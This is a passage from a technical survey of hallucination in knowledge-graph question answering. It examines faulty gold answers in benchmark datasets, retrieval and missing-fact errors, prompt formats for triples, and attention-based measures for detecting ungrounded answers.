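MetaQA is the easiest of the four to interpret because its few templates show which path to follow. WebQSP's paths are short, but its questions vary in wording and Freebase has many more relations. CWQ adds longer chains and extra conditions. PUGG is difficult partly because some Wikidata entities have so many links that Sawczyn and colleagues removed every node connected to more than 1,000 others before retrieving subgraphs.

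The number of gold answers also affects the scores. Sawczyn and colleagues tested a question-answering system that used Llama-4-Scout. On WebQSP, it had an F1 of 59.5 and an exact-match score of 42.8, a gap of nearly 17 points. On CWQ, which has far fewer gold answers per question, the scores were 57.2 and 51.1, a gap of about 6 points. WebQSP's long answer lists probably explain much of the difference. The model returned an average of 3.0 names per WebQSP test question, against 10.2 gold answers, so it often returned too few names for an exact match.

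The results also depend on whether questions or individual answers are counted. The model replied "unknown" to 16.8% of the WebQSP test questions, but these abstentions made up just 5.8% of the answer entries, because an abstention adds one entry while a question with five returned names adds five. Questions with long replies likewise have more influence on a hallucination rate based on node labels.

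### Checking the gold answers by hand

In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang and colleagues examined more than 1,000 question-answer pairs from 16 datasets. KG-RAG (knowledge-graph retrieval-augmented generation) retrieves facts from a graph for a language model to use. The sample included 100 test questions from WebQSP, 300 from CWQ and 60 from each of the other datasets. Two annotators reviewed each pair independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They checked whether the gold answer was factually correct, whether the question was clear and suitable, and whether the formal query, if the dataset supplied one, was faithful.

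The average correctness rate was 57%. FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions, had the highest rate at 98.67%, but many of its questions are very easy. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 90.39% of the set correctly without seeing the graph.

Some gold answers are wrong. WebQSP gives "2005" as the answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis. Others were once right but are now outdated. WebQSP still lists Lamar Odom as Khloé Kardashian's husband, though they divorced in 2016. Freebase stopped receiving updates that year, so its answers to questions about the present become more outdated over time. Other gold answers are incomplete. GraphQuestions, another Freebase dataset, names only the lion as a supporter of the British coat of arms and omits the unicorn.

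The questions have faults as well. In "What does George Wilson do for a living?", the name could refer to several people, including a character in *The Great Gatsby*. "What to do today in Atlanta with kids?" has no factual answer. One CWQ question asks for the time zone of a place "where the time zone is Central Western", and its gold answers are forms of government. CWQ also inherits many of WebQSP's faults because a program generated its questions from WebQSP's.

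The samples are small, so the share of correct entries is uncertain. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 62% for WebQSP and 44% to 55% for CWQ. The failures include poor questions as well as wrong answers, so these figures do not directly give the share of wrong gold answers.

MetaQA had the lowest score in the audit, 20% of 60 pairs, though the paper's text gives 25% in one place. Neither figure is the share of answers that agree with MetaQA's graph, because Zhang and colleagues judged the answers against real-world facts. One of the faulty examples asks for the release dates of films by the director of *Rosemary's Baby*. They mark its list of 18 years as incomplete because it lacks a film from 2023, years after MetaQA appeared. A model that reads the film graph correctly cannot return 2023, and a model that did return it would be hallucinating under the definition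 used here. Gao and colleagues, who checked MetaQA's answers against its own graph, found a different problem, which mostly involved films with the same title.

### A replacement dataset and a more lenient rule

Zhang and colleagues built the dataset KGQAGen-10k with a method meant to prevent such faults. A program starts from a topic in Wikipedia's list of vital articles and collects about 15 neighbouring entities from Wikidata. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, checks whether these facts can support a clear question of at least two hops. If they cannot, it selects entities to explore further, and the program adds their neighbours. Once the facts are sufficient, GPT-4.1 writes the question, the answers, a short list of supporting triples and a SPARQL query.

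The program then runs the query on Wikidata. If the results do not match the proposed answers, a smaller model may rewrite the query up to three times. If they still do not match, the program discards the question. Of 15,451 generated questions, 10,787 remained. The annotators checked 300 of these and judged 289 (96.3%) correct. Because each question has a query, researchers can rerun the queries to update the answers as Wikidata changes.

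The 11 faulty questions show that the check is less strict than it sounds. According to the paper's error analysis, the program accepted a question as long as the query's results overlapped with the proposed answers. One question asks which architect of Costa Rica's national stadium also ran in general elections. Its gold answer is Ricardo Jiménez Oreamuno, a politician who was not an architect. Here the language model that wrote the benchmark hallucinated, and a system that correctly rejected the premise would lose credit.

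The team also proposed a scoring rule, LLM-Assisted Semantic Match (LASM). When a reply fails exact match, GPT-4o-mini judges whether it means the same as the gold answer. The table gives accuracy on the 1,079 test questions under exact match and LASM. In Plan-on-Graph, a language model searches the graph step by step. In the last two rows, the model receives the supporting triples directly, which simulates perfect retrieval.

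| System | Exact match | LASM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no graph | 45.3 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.1, no graph | 47.4 | 57.0 |
| Plan-on-Graph with GPT-4o | 50.7 | 60.2 |
| Llama-2-7B with supporting triples | 69.8 | 73.8 |
| GPT-4o with supporting triples | 82.5 | 84.9 |

Zhang and colleagues treat the gains as correct answers that exact match had missed. Many probably are, but LASM checks only answers that failed exact match, so it can raise a score but never lower it. Any wrong answer that the judge accepts also counts as a gain.

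For GPT-4o, the gain was 8.9 points without the graph and 2.4 points with the supporting triples, probably because a model copies names as they appear in the prompt but may use another form when answering from memory. Alternative names therefore matter less for systems that answer from retrieved triples than for models that answer from memory. Even with the right triples and the more lenient rule, GPT-4o missed about 15% on this measure. Faulty gold answers may explain some of these misses, but they are too rare (3.7% in the hand-checked sample) to explain most of them.

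### How faulty gold answers distort a hallucination rate

A simple model gives an idea of the possible damage. Suppose that each question has one answer, that a share h of the replies is truly wrong, and that a share w of the gold answers is wrong. Suppose also that the two kinds of error are independent and that a wrong reply never happens to match a wrong gold answer. A reply then counts as correct only when both it and the gold answer are right:

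```
measured rate = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − w)
```

If 48% of the gold answers are wrong, as a literal reading of the WebQSP audit would suggest, a perfect system has a measured hallucination rate of 48%. Systems that hallucinate 10% and 20% of the time have measured rates of 53% and 58%, so the measured difference between them is five points instead of ten.

The formula is too pessimistic for WebQSP. Leaving out abstentions, 49% of the answers that Sawczyn and colleagues collected from the WebQSP test questions were hallucinated according to the node label. Solving the formula for h gives a true hallucination rate of about 2%, which is hard to believe. One reason the formula is too pessimistic is that many faulty gold lists are merely incomplete, and a model still gets credit for the names on them.

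For incomplete lists, a better model uses the share c of the true answers that the list includes. If the right names that a model returns are equally likely to be any of the true answers, then

```
measured rate = 1 − (1 − h)c
```

If the gold list is 80% complete, a true hallucination rate of 10% is measured as 28%. The same effect would appear in the five-name reply if the graph linked Nina Holt to a film by Ana Brandt but the gold list left her out by mistake. Only one of the five names would then be a hallucination, but the count by node label would still be two. Adding her to the list would raise F1 from 0.4 to 0.5.

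Wrong gold answers can also make a hallucination rate too low when a system makes the same mistake as the dataset. Both formulas assume this never happens, but it is common on MetaQA because many systems merge films that share a title, as the gold answers do.

On WebQSP and CWQ, outdated and incomplete gold answers probably make measured hallucination rates too high, especially for newer models trained on more recent facts. On MetaQA, the rates measure fairly reliably whether a system follows the graph as a set of names, but they don't count errors that come from treating different films with the same title as one. Researchers can estimate how far off the rates are in either case by checking a random sample of replies against the graph by hand, including some that the rule marked as correct.

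## Errors from finding the wrong part of the graph, or from missing facts

Many wrong answers originate before the language model reads any triples. The system may start from the wrong entity or retrieve a subgraph without the needed facts, and sometimes the graph itself lacks a fact or contains an incorrect one. In *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) classified the failures of several systems on deliberately incomplete graphs. In about 70% of the failures, the system had not retrieved any path that supported the right answer.

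### Starting from the wrong entity

If a system confuses *The Salt Road* with another film, its answer will be wrong even if every later step is correct. True triples about the other film will support that answer, so a check of the retrieved subgraph may not reveal the error.

Early results on MetaQA show that systems perform worse when few topic entities are labelled for training. VRN, the system that Zhang and colleagues published with the benchmark, lost 15.5 points on one-hop questions and 24.2 on three-hop questions. Two of their baselines lost far more on one-hop questions: subgraph embeddings fell from 95.7% to 39.5%, and the key-value memory network from 95.8% to 35.8%. All the systems began with an entity recogniser trained on the labelled questions, but only VRN kept improving its recogniser during the main training.

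Dividing VRN's scores in this test by its original scores gives a rough estimate of how often it found the right topic entity. Assuming a wrong topic always led to a wrong answer and nothing else changed, VRN found the right one in 84% of one-hop and two-hop questions but only 61% of three-hop questions. The gap fits VRN's training method, which uses the known answer to infer which topic the question could be about. Zhang and colleagues report that this greatly improved the recogniser on one-hop and two-hop questions but only marginally on three-hop questions, where the reasoning is harder.

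The experiment overstates the problem for written questions because Zhang and colleagues chose not to use exact name matching. Matching would find most names in MetaQA, but it fails when a name is mistyped or shared. "Michael", for example, could be a film or an actor, and only the rest of the question can show which is meant.

Newer systems often match names by similarity. *Beyond Explicit Edges* (Gao and Metaxas, 2026) uses a language model to pick out the names in a question, then takes the node whose embedding (a vector representing its meaning) is closest to each. This tolerates variant spellings, but it returns a node even when the graph does not contain the entity, so the search for a missing film starts from whichever node is most similar. *Don't Worry About Quality* (Ma, Qin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the three nodes that best match the words of the name, which is less likely to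 miss the right node but gives the search more wrong starting points.

### What each retrieval method leaves out

The simplest retrieval method is neighbourhood expansion, which collects every triple within a fixed number of hops of the topic entity. It misses only what lies beyond that distance, but the result soon becomes too large for a prompt. Consider the question "Who directed the other films of the actors in this film?" Suppose that the film has four actors, that each appeared in five other films, and that all those films and their directors are different:

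```
film → actors           4          =  4 triples
actors → other films    4 × 5      = 20 triples
other films → directors 4 × 5 × 1  = 20 triples
total                              = 44 triples
```

These are only the triples that the question needs. MetaQA has about eight triples per film, so collecting every triple about the 21 films would give roughly 168. Expanding through a common genre could add thousands more. Zhang and colleagues warn in their 2025 audit of datasets that a few hops from a well-connected entity can yield thousands of nodes and edges.

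Suppose the prompt has room for 20 triples. The best selection completes only nine of the 20 paths, using two triples for actors, nine for films and nine for directors. A random selection from the 44 completes any given path about 9% of the time, or fewer than two paths on average. A model that names only the directors its prompt supports has a recall of at most 45%. The loss would not show up in Hits@1, since one complete path is enough for full marks.

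Top-k similarity search keeps the prompt short by embedding the question and each triple, then keeping the k triples closest to the question. Sawczyn and colleagues tried this with k = 100. Because the method scores each triple separately, it can drop one that the path to the answer needs. In the invented film graph, the question "Who acted in the other films by the director of *The Salt Road*?" shares a title and a relation with (The Salt Road, directed_by, Ana Brandt). It shares no name with (Night Ferry, starred_actors, Iris Cole), which contains an answer. That triple looks no more relevant than (Glass Harbour, starred_actors, Leo Marsh), although the graph does not link *Glass Harbour* to the director.

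The prize-collecting Steiner tree method tries to keep paths whole. It gives relevant parts of the graph a prize, charges a cost for each edge, and looks for the connected subgraph with the highest total. With prizes on nodes only, the total is

```
value = sum of node prizes − cost × number of edges
```

Suppose each edge subtracts 1 from the score, and the prizes are 5 for *The Salt Road*, 2 for Ana Brandt, 0 for *Night Ferry*, and 2 each for Iris Cole and Paul Wren. Ignoring other nodes, the full path to both actors scores 11 − 4 = 7, while stopping at Ana Brandt scores 7 − 1 = 6. The method therefore keeps the full path, including *Night Ferry* despite its prize of 0. If the two actors had prizes of 1 each, the full path would score only 9 − 4 = 5, so the method would stop at Ana Brandt and drop both answers.

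Sawczyn and colleagues used this method for their main tests, after expanding the neighbourhood, and note that gold answers may be missing from the resulting subgraph. Their model must choose from the subgraph's nodes, so when the gold answers are missing, it can avoid hallucinating only by abstaining.

Zhou and colleagues describe a system that answered "Pace University" when asked for the source of New York City's mortgage estimates. The system could have reached the US housing department through Manhattan in the graph, but its retriever returned paths about phone numbers and service locations instead.

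*Mindful-RAG* (2024) examined failures on WebQSP and attributed most of them to the model's reasoning rather than to retrieval. WebQSP's paths are short and its graph usually contains the needed fact, whereas Zhou and colleagues removed the direct fact, so their systems had to find a less obvious path.

### Deleting facts to see what happens

In an early test of missing facts, Saxena, Tripathi and Talukdar (2020) evaluated their system EmbedKGQA on MetaQA after randomly deleting half of the graph's triples. They kept the questions and gold answers. A given one-hop path then has a 50% chance of surviving, a two-hop path 25% and a three-hop path 12.5%. A question with many answers is more likely to keep a path to at least one of them, which is enough for hits@1. For example, if ten three-hop paths share no triples, there is a 74% chance that at least one survives.

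EmbedKGQA can find a gold answer even when the deletion has broken every path to it. It learns a vector for each entity and relation from the remaining triples, so that a scoring function φ(subject, relation, object) is high for recorded facts. To answer a question, it replaces the relation vector with a vector for the question and picks the entity with the highest score. A correct answer gets full credit in the test, although it is a prediction that the reduced graph may not support.

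Random deletion may also leave too little information to answer a question, as Zhou and colleagues point out, in which case a lower score does not show poor reasoning. Liu, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Debate over Mixed-knowledge* that real gaps are irregular and that random deletion does not reproduce them, so they built a dataset from actual updates to knowledge instead.

Zhou and colleagues addressed the first weakness with BRINK, a benchmark in which the missing fact can be inferred. A program searches a graph for rules, such as "a child of X's parent is X's sibling". It then deletes a fact that follows from a rule and keeps the facts needed to infer it. For example, it might delete the triple naming Jaxon as Justin Bieber's brother but keep the triples naming both as children of Jeremy Bieber. GPT-4 turns the deleted fact into a question.

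The benchmark covers a synthetic graph of family relations, a part of Freebase called FB15k-237, and a large part of Wikidata. In most tests, random numbers replace the names of entities so a model cannot recognise them and answer from memory.

Almost all systems did worse on the incomplete graphs. The results for Generate-on-Graph, a system designed to fill gaps, show how an ordinary score can hide the effect of missing facts. The "deleted-fact answer" below is the entity in the triple that the program removed. Its share is the product of two of the paper's measures.

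| Graph | Questions with any right answer | Questions with the deleted-fact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Family, complete | 60% | 58% |
| Family, incomplete | 58% | 16% |
| FB15k-237, complete | 46% | 26% |
| FB15k-237, incomplete | 20% | 5% |

On the family graph, the system still found at least one correct answer almost as often as before, because many questions have several. But it rarely inferred the missing answer.

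Scores fell less for systems trained on the task. Under a looser scoring rule, RoG, which trains a model to plan paths of relations, fell from 69.5% to 63.0%, while Plan-on-Graph, which uses a model not trained on the task, fell from 57.6% to 45.3%. These tests used Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, so newer models may do better. When Zhou and colleagues supplied both the relevant path and the rule, even GPT-3.5 answered 84% to 88% of the questions, and GPT-4o answered 90% to 94%. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in finding the path and recognizing that it was relevant.

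Some of BRINK's rules give answers that are only probable. The program accepted rules whose predictions matched recorded facts as little as 30% of the time, partly because true facts may be missing from the graph. One rule infers that the budget of *Annie Hall* was in US dollars from the film's country, a place in that country and the currency used there. This is likely, but a film's budget can be in a foreign currency. Other answers follow with certainty. For example, if the graph records that Ian Holm's spouse is Penelope Wilton, then Penelope Wilton's spouse is Ian Holm. BRINK scores both kinds of answer as correct.

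### Which missing facts matter most

The effect of a missing fact depends on where it is in the graph. *MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 systems on 1,050 questions from KGQAGen-10k, each paired with a small graph of supporting facts. It then removed about 30% of the edges in several ways, including removing edges at random, removing edges that touched the topic entity but not an answer, and removing edges at or near the answers. The table shows the loss in F1 for some of the systems, where a negative number is an improvement.

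| System | F1 with all facts | Random loss | Loss near topic | Loss near answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSM, a trained graph model | 46.7 | 3.0 | −24.1 | 12.1 |
| Think-on-Graph | 79.5 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| Generate-on-Graph | 81.7 | 12.1 | 2.3 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted directly | 85.3 | 11.1 | 3.0 | 21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, prompted directly | 90.0 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 17.0 |

Removing facts near the answer hurt every system the most, lowering scores by 10.3 to 21.3 points. The four language models prompted directly lost an average of 30.2 points on questions with several answers and 14.4 points on questions with one. Losses were smaller when the supporting graph was large, probably because it offered other routes to the answer.

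Wang and colleagues suggest that removing facts near the topic entity sometimes helps by reducing distractions. NSM's gain of 24.1 points is hard to explain any other way. But small losses may also mean that a model can guess the answer from an incomplete chain. If the prompt lacks the triple linking *The Salt Road* to Ana Brandt but still lists the cast of *Night Ferry*, a model may name that cast. The names count as correct under F1, although nothing in the prompt connects them to the film in the question.

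Neither this experiment nor BRINK measures how often models hallucinate when a fact is missing, because F1 is zero for both "unknown" and a wrong name. When the remaining facts no longer determine an answer, "unknown" is the right reply, but it still lowers the score. Sawczyn and colleagues counted abstentions, but their tests did not separate missing facts from other causes.

### Filling the gap from the graph or from memory

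A system can try to predict a missing fact from the rest of the graph. El Khatib and Difallah (2026), in *Explore-over-Graph*, do this in two steps. They first find relations that are common for the type of entity in question:

```
score(relation | entity) = count of relation among entities of that type
                           / count of all relations among them
```

Most films have a director, so the system will try `directed_by` for *Glass Harbour* even though the graph has no such triple. An embedding model like EmbedKGQA's then ranks possible directors, and a language model chooses among them. On incomplete versions of WebQSP and CWQ, this method did better than comparable systems without training on the task. On complete graphs, it did about as well as Plan-on-Graph.

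The method takes its candidates from the graph's own patterns, so it is unlikely to invent a name, but the link it chooses can still be false. For example, a model might predict that Ana Brandt directed *Glass Harbour* because she directed another film with Leo Marsh. She did direct it in the earlier example, but the same pattern would support the prediction even if she hadn't.

Generate-on-Graph instead asks the language model to supply the missing triple, using related triples as context. The case for this is strong when the facts are well known. *Generate-on-Graph* (2024) deleted 40% of the key triples and found that Think-on-Graph, which searches the remaining graph, did worse than the same model with no graph. Having the model generate the missing triples improved hits@1 on CWQ by an average of 5.0% over other prompting methods.

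WebQSP and CWQ favour this approach because models already know many of the answers. In El Khatib and Difallah's tests, GPT-5.5 answered 79.1% of WebQSP questions and 74.0% of CWQ questions without a graph. A high score on an incomplete version of either dataset may therefore be a poor measure of how well a system uses the graph.

Generate-on-Graph did poorly on BRINK when random numbers replaced names, which prevents the model from using its memory. Wang and colleagues kept the names in their experiment, but Generate-on-Graph's performance still fell more than Think-on-Graph's when facts near the answer were missing and both used the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. A smaller model may remember too little to fill the gaps reliably.

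Zhou and colleagues also tested their systems with ordinary names restored, and F1 rose markedly, but Freebase's official identifiers helped little more than random numbers. The researchers take this as evidence that the systems rely on memory. Memory is probably part of the explanation, but names also make a graph easier to search and read. The name "Manhattan" identifies a node as a place in New York City, which may help a model choose the right path even if it hasn't memorized the answer.

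A correct answer from the model's memory counts as a hallucination here, but it can still help someone who only wants to know who directed a film. When a company queries its own records or a doctor checks a patient's, the model has no legitimate memory of the facts, and a plausible guess could do harm.

A system could offer answers from memory if it labelled them as coming from outside the graph. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) separates whether an added fact is correct from whether anyone can trace it to a source, and proposes favouring traceable facts when filling gaps.

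### False and noisy triples

A graph can also contain facts that are false, too vague or attached to the wrong entity. This is a particular risk when a language model builds the graph from text. Ma and colleagues checked by hand what five models extracted for 600 questions from three text-based datasets. The models made similar kinds of error in different proportions:

- A vague relation replaced a precise one. "Nominated for" an Academy Award became "associated with" it.
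- Two things from one sentence gained a link that the sentence did not state. Karl Marx was born in Trier and studied in Bonn, and the graph recorded "Trier, related_to, Bonn".
- The meaning was reversed. A report that did not find a link between a drug and strokes became a triple that asserted one.
- A fact needed to connect two others was missing.
- A date or other condition disappeared.

If a model repeats the graph's false claim about the drug, its answer is not a hallucination by the definition used here, but the model that built the graph did hallucinate with respect to its source text. Anyone evaluating such a system needs to check the answer against both the text and the graph.

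Gao and Metaxas describe another fault, in which a graph represents one thing as several nodes. From an article on butterflies, one program produced separate nodes for "butterfly", "butterflies", "adult butterflies" and "female butterflies". A search that reaches one of these nodes cannot continue to facts attached to another unless an edge connects them. Merging the nodes permanently would cause the opposite error, because the graph would then imply that all butterflies lay eggs. MetaQA has this kind of error where it merges films with the same title. Gao and Metaxas's system, INSES, adds temporary links between similar nodes during each search and uses a language model to discard irrelevant facts. In their experiments, these links improved accuracy more than any other part of the system.

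Ma and colleagues instead fall back on the original text when the graph looks unreliable. Their system, CS-RAG, breaks a question into single steps, finds candidate triples for each and turns the candidates' relevance scores into probabilities p. It then calculates the effective number of candidates:

```
N = 1 / Σ p²
```

Probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give N = 1.5, so one candidate clearly leads. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give N = 2.9. The limit used for HotpotQA, one of the datasets, is 2.0, so the search continues from the candidates in the first case. In the second, it retrieves text passages for that step and does not start the next step from the candidates.

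This made the system much less sensitive to graph quality. The table shows token F1 on HotpotQA with graphs built by a very small model, Qwen-3-1.7B, and by GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Graph by Qwen-3-1.7B | Graph by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2 | 22.8 | 64.7 |
| GFM-RAG | 28.5 | 68.0 |
| NeuroPath | 34.2 | 64.9 |
| CS-RAG | 66.4 | 69.8 |

Much of this stability comes from using the graph less. Only 15.6% of steps passed the check with the weaker graph, compared with 61.5% with the better one. Even with the better graph, a stricter limit of 1.2 let only 20.4% of steps pass and raised F1 to 72.1, but it also made prompts longer and retrieval slower. On the 2WikiMultihopQA dataset, a moderate limit worked best, and GFM-RAG beat CS-RAG by 76.9 to 71.0 when both used the GPT-4o-mini graph.

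The check also measures how clearly one candidate leads, not whether it is true, so a single false triple with no competitors gives N = 1 and passes. On HotpotQA with the weaker graph, GPT-4o-mini judged that about 11% of the steps that passed had no candidate supported by the evidence. The remedy needs reliable source text, which a graph such as Wikidata does not always come with.

Other papers try to clean the graph before anyone queries it. *Less is More* (2025) has a language model score the reliability of each triple and removes those below a threshold. *Can LLMs be Good Graph Judge for Knowledge Graph Construction?* (2024) trains a model for this task and reports over 90% accuracy. But such a filter also creates gaps when it rejects true triples. If it rejected 10% of them, independently of one another, only 73% of correct three-hop paths would survive.

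## Errors in how the model reads the facts it is given

A model can answer wrongly even when the prompt contains every triple it needs. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave six recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a subgraph of 50 Wikidata triples for each question. Their average F1 was about 0.88 on one-hop questions and 0.56 on two-hop questions. The triples included the answer for 76 of the 82 questions across both types. Missing answers can explain at most 17 of the 44 points by which the two-hop average fell short of a perfect score. Faulty gold answers may explain some of the rest, but the models probably misread many of the subgraphs.

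Researchers have looked for the cause of these errors both in the text used to represent the graph and inside the model. The model may attend to the wrong triples, or what it learned in training may override the right ones.

### What a graph loses when it becomes text

Linearisation puts a graph's triples into the prompt in one order, although the graph itself doesn't order them. Twenty triples can be ordered in about 2.4 quintillion ways, all of which describe the same graph. In the order used, triples that form a chain may be far apart.

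*KG-LLM-Bench* (Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues, 2025) tested how well seven models from 2024 read knowledge-graph facts supplied as text. Each prompt contained 200 triples about historical countries, written in one of five formats. The easiest task was checking whether a triple was present, and the hardest was finding the shortest path between two entities. Amazon's Nova Pro found the shortest path in up to 47% of cases, but no other model did better than 17%. Most models scored between 40% and 60% when counting an entity's links or the properties of its neighbours.

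The format of the facts changed a model's overall score by up to 17.5 points. Models averaged 42% with a nested JSON format and 34% with JSON-LD, a format for linked data that identifies things by web address. JSON-LD prompts were also about five times as long as prompts with a plain list of triples. But the best format varied by model and task. Formats that group triples by subject helped with counting, while the plain list helped with finding the most connected entity, probably because that entity's name appears most often in the list.

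Format matters less for ordinary questions, which depend less on the shape of the graph. Canedo compared seven formats on 125 questions. Five had F1 scores between 0.580 and 0.589, while JSON-LD and RDF/XML scored about 0.50. In these two, relations appeared only as Wikidata codes, such as P166 for "award received", whereas the other five included readable names. The missing names probably explain most of the gap, although Canedo did not test names and syntax separately.

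The best and worst formats differed by 0.234 on one-hop questions but only 0.036 on three-hop questions. The three-hop questions came from a different dataset, in which only 16 of 43 subgraphs contained the answer, so a clearer format often could not have helped the model find it. The smaller difference therefore does not show that format stops mattering as chains grow longer.

Placing the triples on the answer path together, instead of scattering them at random, changed F1 by only 0.006, and the result was similar with 200 triples in the prompt. F1 fell from 0.578 with the full subgraph to 0.520 when Canedo split the chain into steps, giving the models only the correct triples for one hop at a time along with the previous step's answer. Both changes should have helped if the models' main difficulty were connecting distant lines of text.

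Earlier studies disagreed about whether to rewrite triples as fluent sentences. *Retrieve-Rewrite-Answer* (2023) found that its rewritten text helped Llama-2-13B more than raw triples did on MetaQA. *Large Language Models Can Better Understand Knowledge Graphs Than We Thought* (2024) found that unordered triples worked better on fact-heavy questions, even compared with sentences written by people. Canedo's experiment does not settle this, because its "prose" format consists of bare triples with full stops, such as "Sungkyunkwan University country South Korea." Weaker models may also be more sensitive to format, as the gap between formats was 0.160 for the three smaller models and 0.062 for the three larger ones.

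A correct answer does not prove that a model read the triples properly. Canedo also required the models to cite the triples they had used, and on average about 15% of the citations matched nothing in the subgraph. Answers were most accurate with a format called Turtle, but invented citations were also most common with it. A model can apparently find or remember the right name and then make up the evidence for it.

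### Measuring what the model attends to

Li and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model, proposing two measures in a December 2025 study. The first measures the model's attention to the answer path, and the second measures how closely its internal vectors match the triples. They extended the work in a 2026 paper for the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

The attention measure is called Path Reliance Degree (PRD) in the 2025 paper and Structural Shortcut Reliance (SSR) in the ACL paper, with the same formula. The path consists of all triples on the shortest routes between the question's entity and the gold answers. If α_path is the share of an attention head's weight that falls on path triples as the model writes an answer token, and α_other is the rest, then

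```
PRD = average of (α_path − α_other)
```

over all layers, heads and answer tokens. Suppose that a model has only two heads and writes a one-token answer. One head puts 0.9 of its weight on the path and the other puts 0.7:

```
PRD = ((0.9 − 0.1) + (0.7 − 0.3)) / 2 = 0.6
```

Because the two shares add up to 1, the measure equals twice the average share on the path, minus 1. It ranges from −1, when none of the attention is on the path, to 1, when all of it is.

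Li and colleagues expected hallucinated answers to have high path reliance. In their account, a model may follow the most obvious link from the question to a plausible answer and neglect the surrounding triples, which could confirm the answer or rule it out.

Their Semantic Alignment Score (SAS) compares the answer with a set of triples that includes the path and some neighbouring facts. For each answer token, they take the model's vector h from near the top layer. They also run each triple's text through the same model and average the resulting vectors to get g. The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Each token gets its highest cosine with any triple, and the answer gets the average:

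```
SAS(token) = max over triples i of cos(h, g_i)
SAS        = average of SAS(token) over the answer
```

Suppose that a model answers "Ana Brandt" in two tokens, and that the set contains the three triples about *The Salt Road* from the invented film graph, which give its director, actor and year:

```
"Ana":     max(0.45, 0.30, 0.20) = 0.45
"Brandt":  max(0.35, 0.39, 0.15) = 0.39
SAS = (0.45 + 0.39) / 2 = 0.42
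```

"Brandt" gets its score from the triple about the actor, Leo Marsh, although the question is about the director. The measure counts closeness to any triple in the set, so a wrong name copied from a neighbouring triple could also score well.

The vector h combines the attention and feed-forward outputs of every layer up to that point. A low score could therefore mean that the feed-forward layers have drifted from the supplied facts towards memory, as Li and colleagues interpret it, but it could equally result from attention failing to bring in the right fact.

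### The test on 5,000 one-hop questions

Li and colleagues used Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, to answer 5,000 questions from MetaQA's one-hop validation set. Each prompt contained 20 triples. A program first added the complete path to the gold answers, then the neighbours with the most connections to the path, the question and the answer, so retrieval could not have caused the errors. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it failed their lenient token-F1 test.

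Hallucinated answers had slightly higher path reliance than correct ones and clearly lower alignment. The averages differed by 0.18 and 0.60 standard deviations, respectively. If the scores follow bell curves, a random hallucinated answer has higher path reliance than a random correct one about 55% of the time and lower alignment about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With 5,000 questions, even the small difference in path reliance is statistically significant, but it is little help in judging whether any single answer is hallucinated.

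The team then split the answers at the median of each measure, which gave four groups:

| Path reliance | Alignment | Hallucinated | Average PRD | Average SAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 9.5% | 0.752 | 0.421 |
| Low | High | 5.0% | 0.701 | 0.452 |
| Low | Low | 22.2% | 0.707 | 0.340 |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 0.754 | 0.344 |

As expected, answers with low path reliance and high alignment were the most reliable, but the least reliable group also had low path reliance. The researchers suggest that broad attention makes answers less reliable when the model fails to absorb what it attends to, because it then works from scattered and weak signals.

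The reported figures are not fully consistent. By the usual formula, the test statistics and effect sizes imply about 360 hallucinated answers, or 7%, but four groups of similar size with the rates in the table would give about 12%. The rates are therefore best read as approximate.

The ACL paper reports the same test statistics, medians and hallucination rates for one-hop questions. These results come from one experiment that appears in both papers, so they are not a replication. The new evidence comes from other datasets and models.

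### Longer questions, tables and newer models

For the ACL paper, Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on MetaQA's two-hop questions and on 2,000 questions from WikiTableQuestions, a dataset of questions about tables. They turned each table cell into a triple of row, column and value. For tables, the "path" is the one or two triples that link the question to the answer cell.

| Path reliance | Alignment | Hallucinated, two hops | Hallucinated, tables |
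|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| Low | High | 14.8% | 80.9% |
| Low | Low | 18.4% | 87.5% |
| High | Low | 54.4% | 85.9% |

On two-hop questions, the group with high path reliance and low alignment did worst, which fits the shortcut theory much better than the one-hop result does. Li and colleagues conclude that alignment is the more stable signal, because the group with low path reliance and high alignment always does best and the worst group always has low alignment. Both observations are correct, but on two-hop questions the hallucination rate differs more with path reliance. It averages 45% in the two groups with high path reliance and 17% in the two with low path reliance, compared with 36% for low alignment and 26% for high alignment. Answers with high scores on both measures were hallucinated twice as often as answers with low scores on both.

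The table results are less informative because the model hallucinated in more than four out of five answers in every group, and only seven points separate the best group from the worst.

On three-hop questions, hallucinated answers again had higher average path reliance than correct ones (0.734 versus 0.642). On CWQ, the averages were 0.595 and 0.523. Two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, showed differences in the same directions as Llama-2. However, the worst group on three-hop questions, as in the one-hop test, had low scores on both measures, so the two-hop pattern does not simply grow stronger with each hop.

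In one of two control analyses, Li and colleagues shuffled only the triples that were not on the path. Path reliance before and after the shuffle had a rank correlation of 0.881, so the order of the surrounding triples has little effect on the measure. But since the path triples never moved, the control does not show whether their position in the prompt attracts attention.

The other control compared the path alone with a larger set that included neighbouring facts. Hallucinated answers still had higher scores, but the average AUC was 0.562, not far above guessing. The paper presents these controls as evidence that neither measure is an artefact of graph structure or shared words. But both controls test path reliance, so alignment may still partly measure word overlap between the answer and the triples.

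### Whether attention to the path is a fault

Li and colleagues define the path by its end point, the gold answer, so for a one-hop question it contains exactly the evidence the model should use. Calling it a "shortcut" is misleading for these questions. The path for "Who directed *The Salt Road*?" is the single triple (The Salt Road, directed_by, Ana Brandt). A model that attended only to this triple would have the highest possible path reliance and all the evidence it needs to answer correctly. The film's year and cast cannot confirm who directed it.

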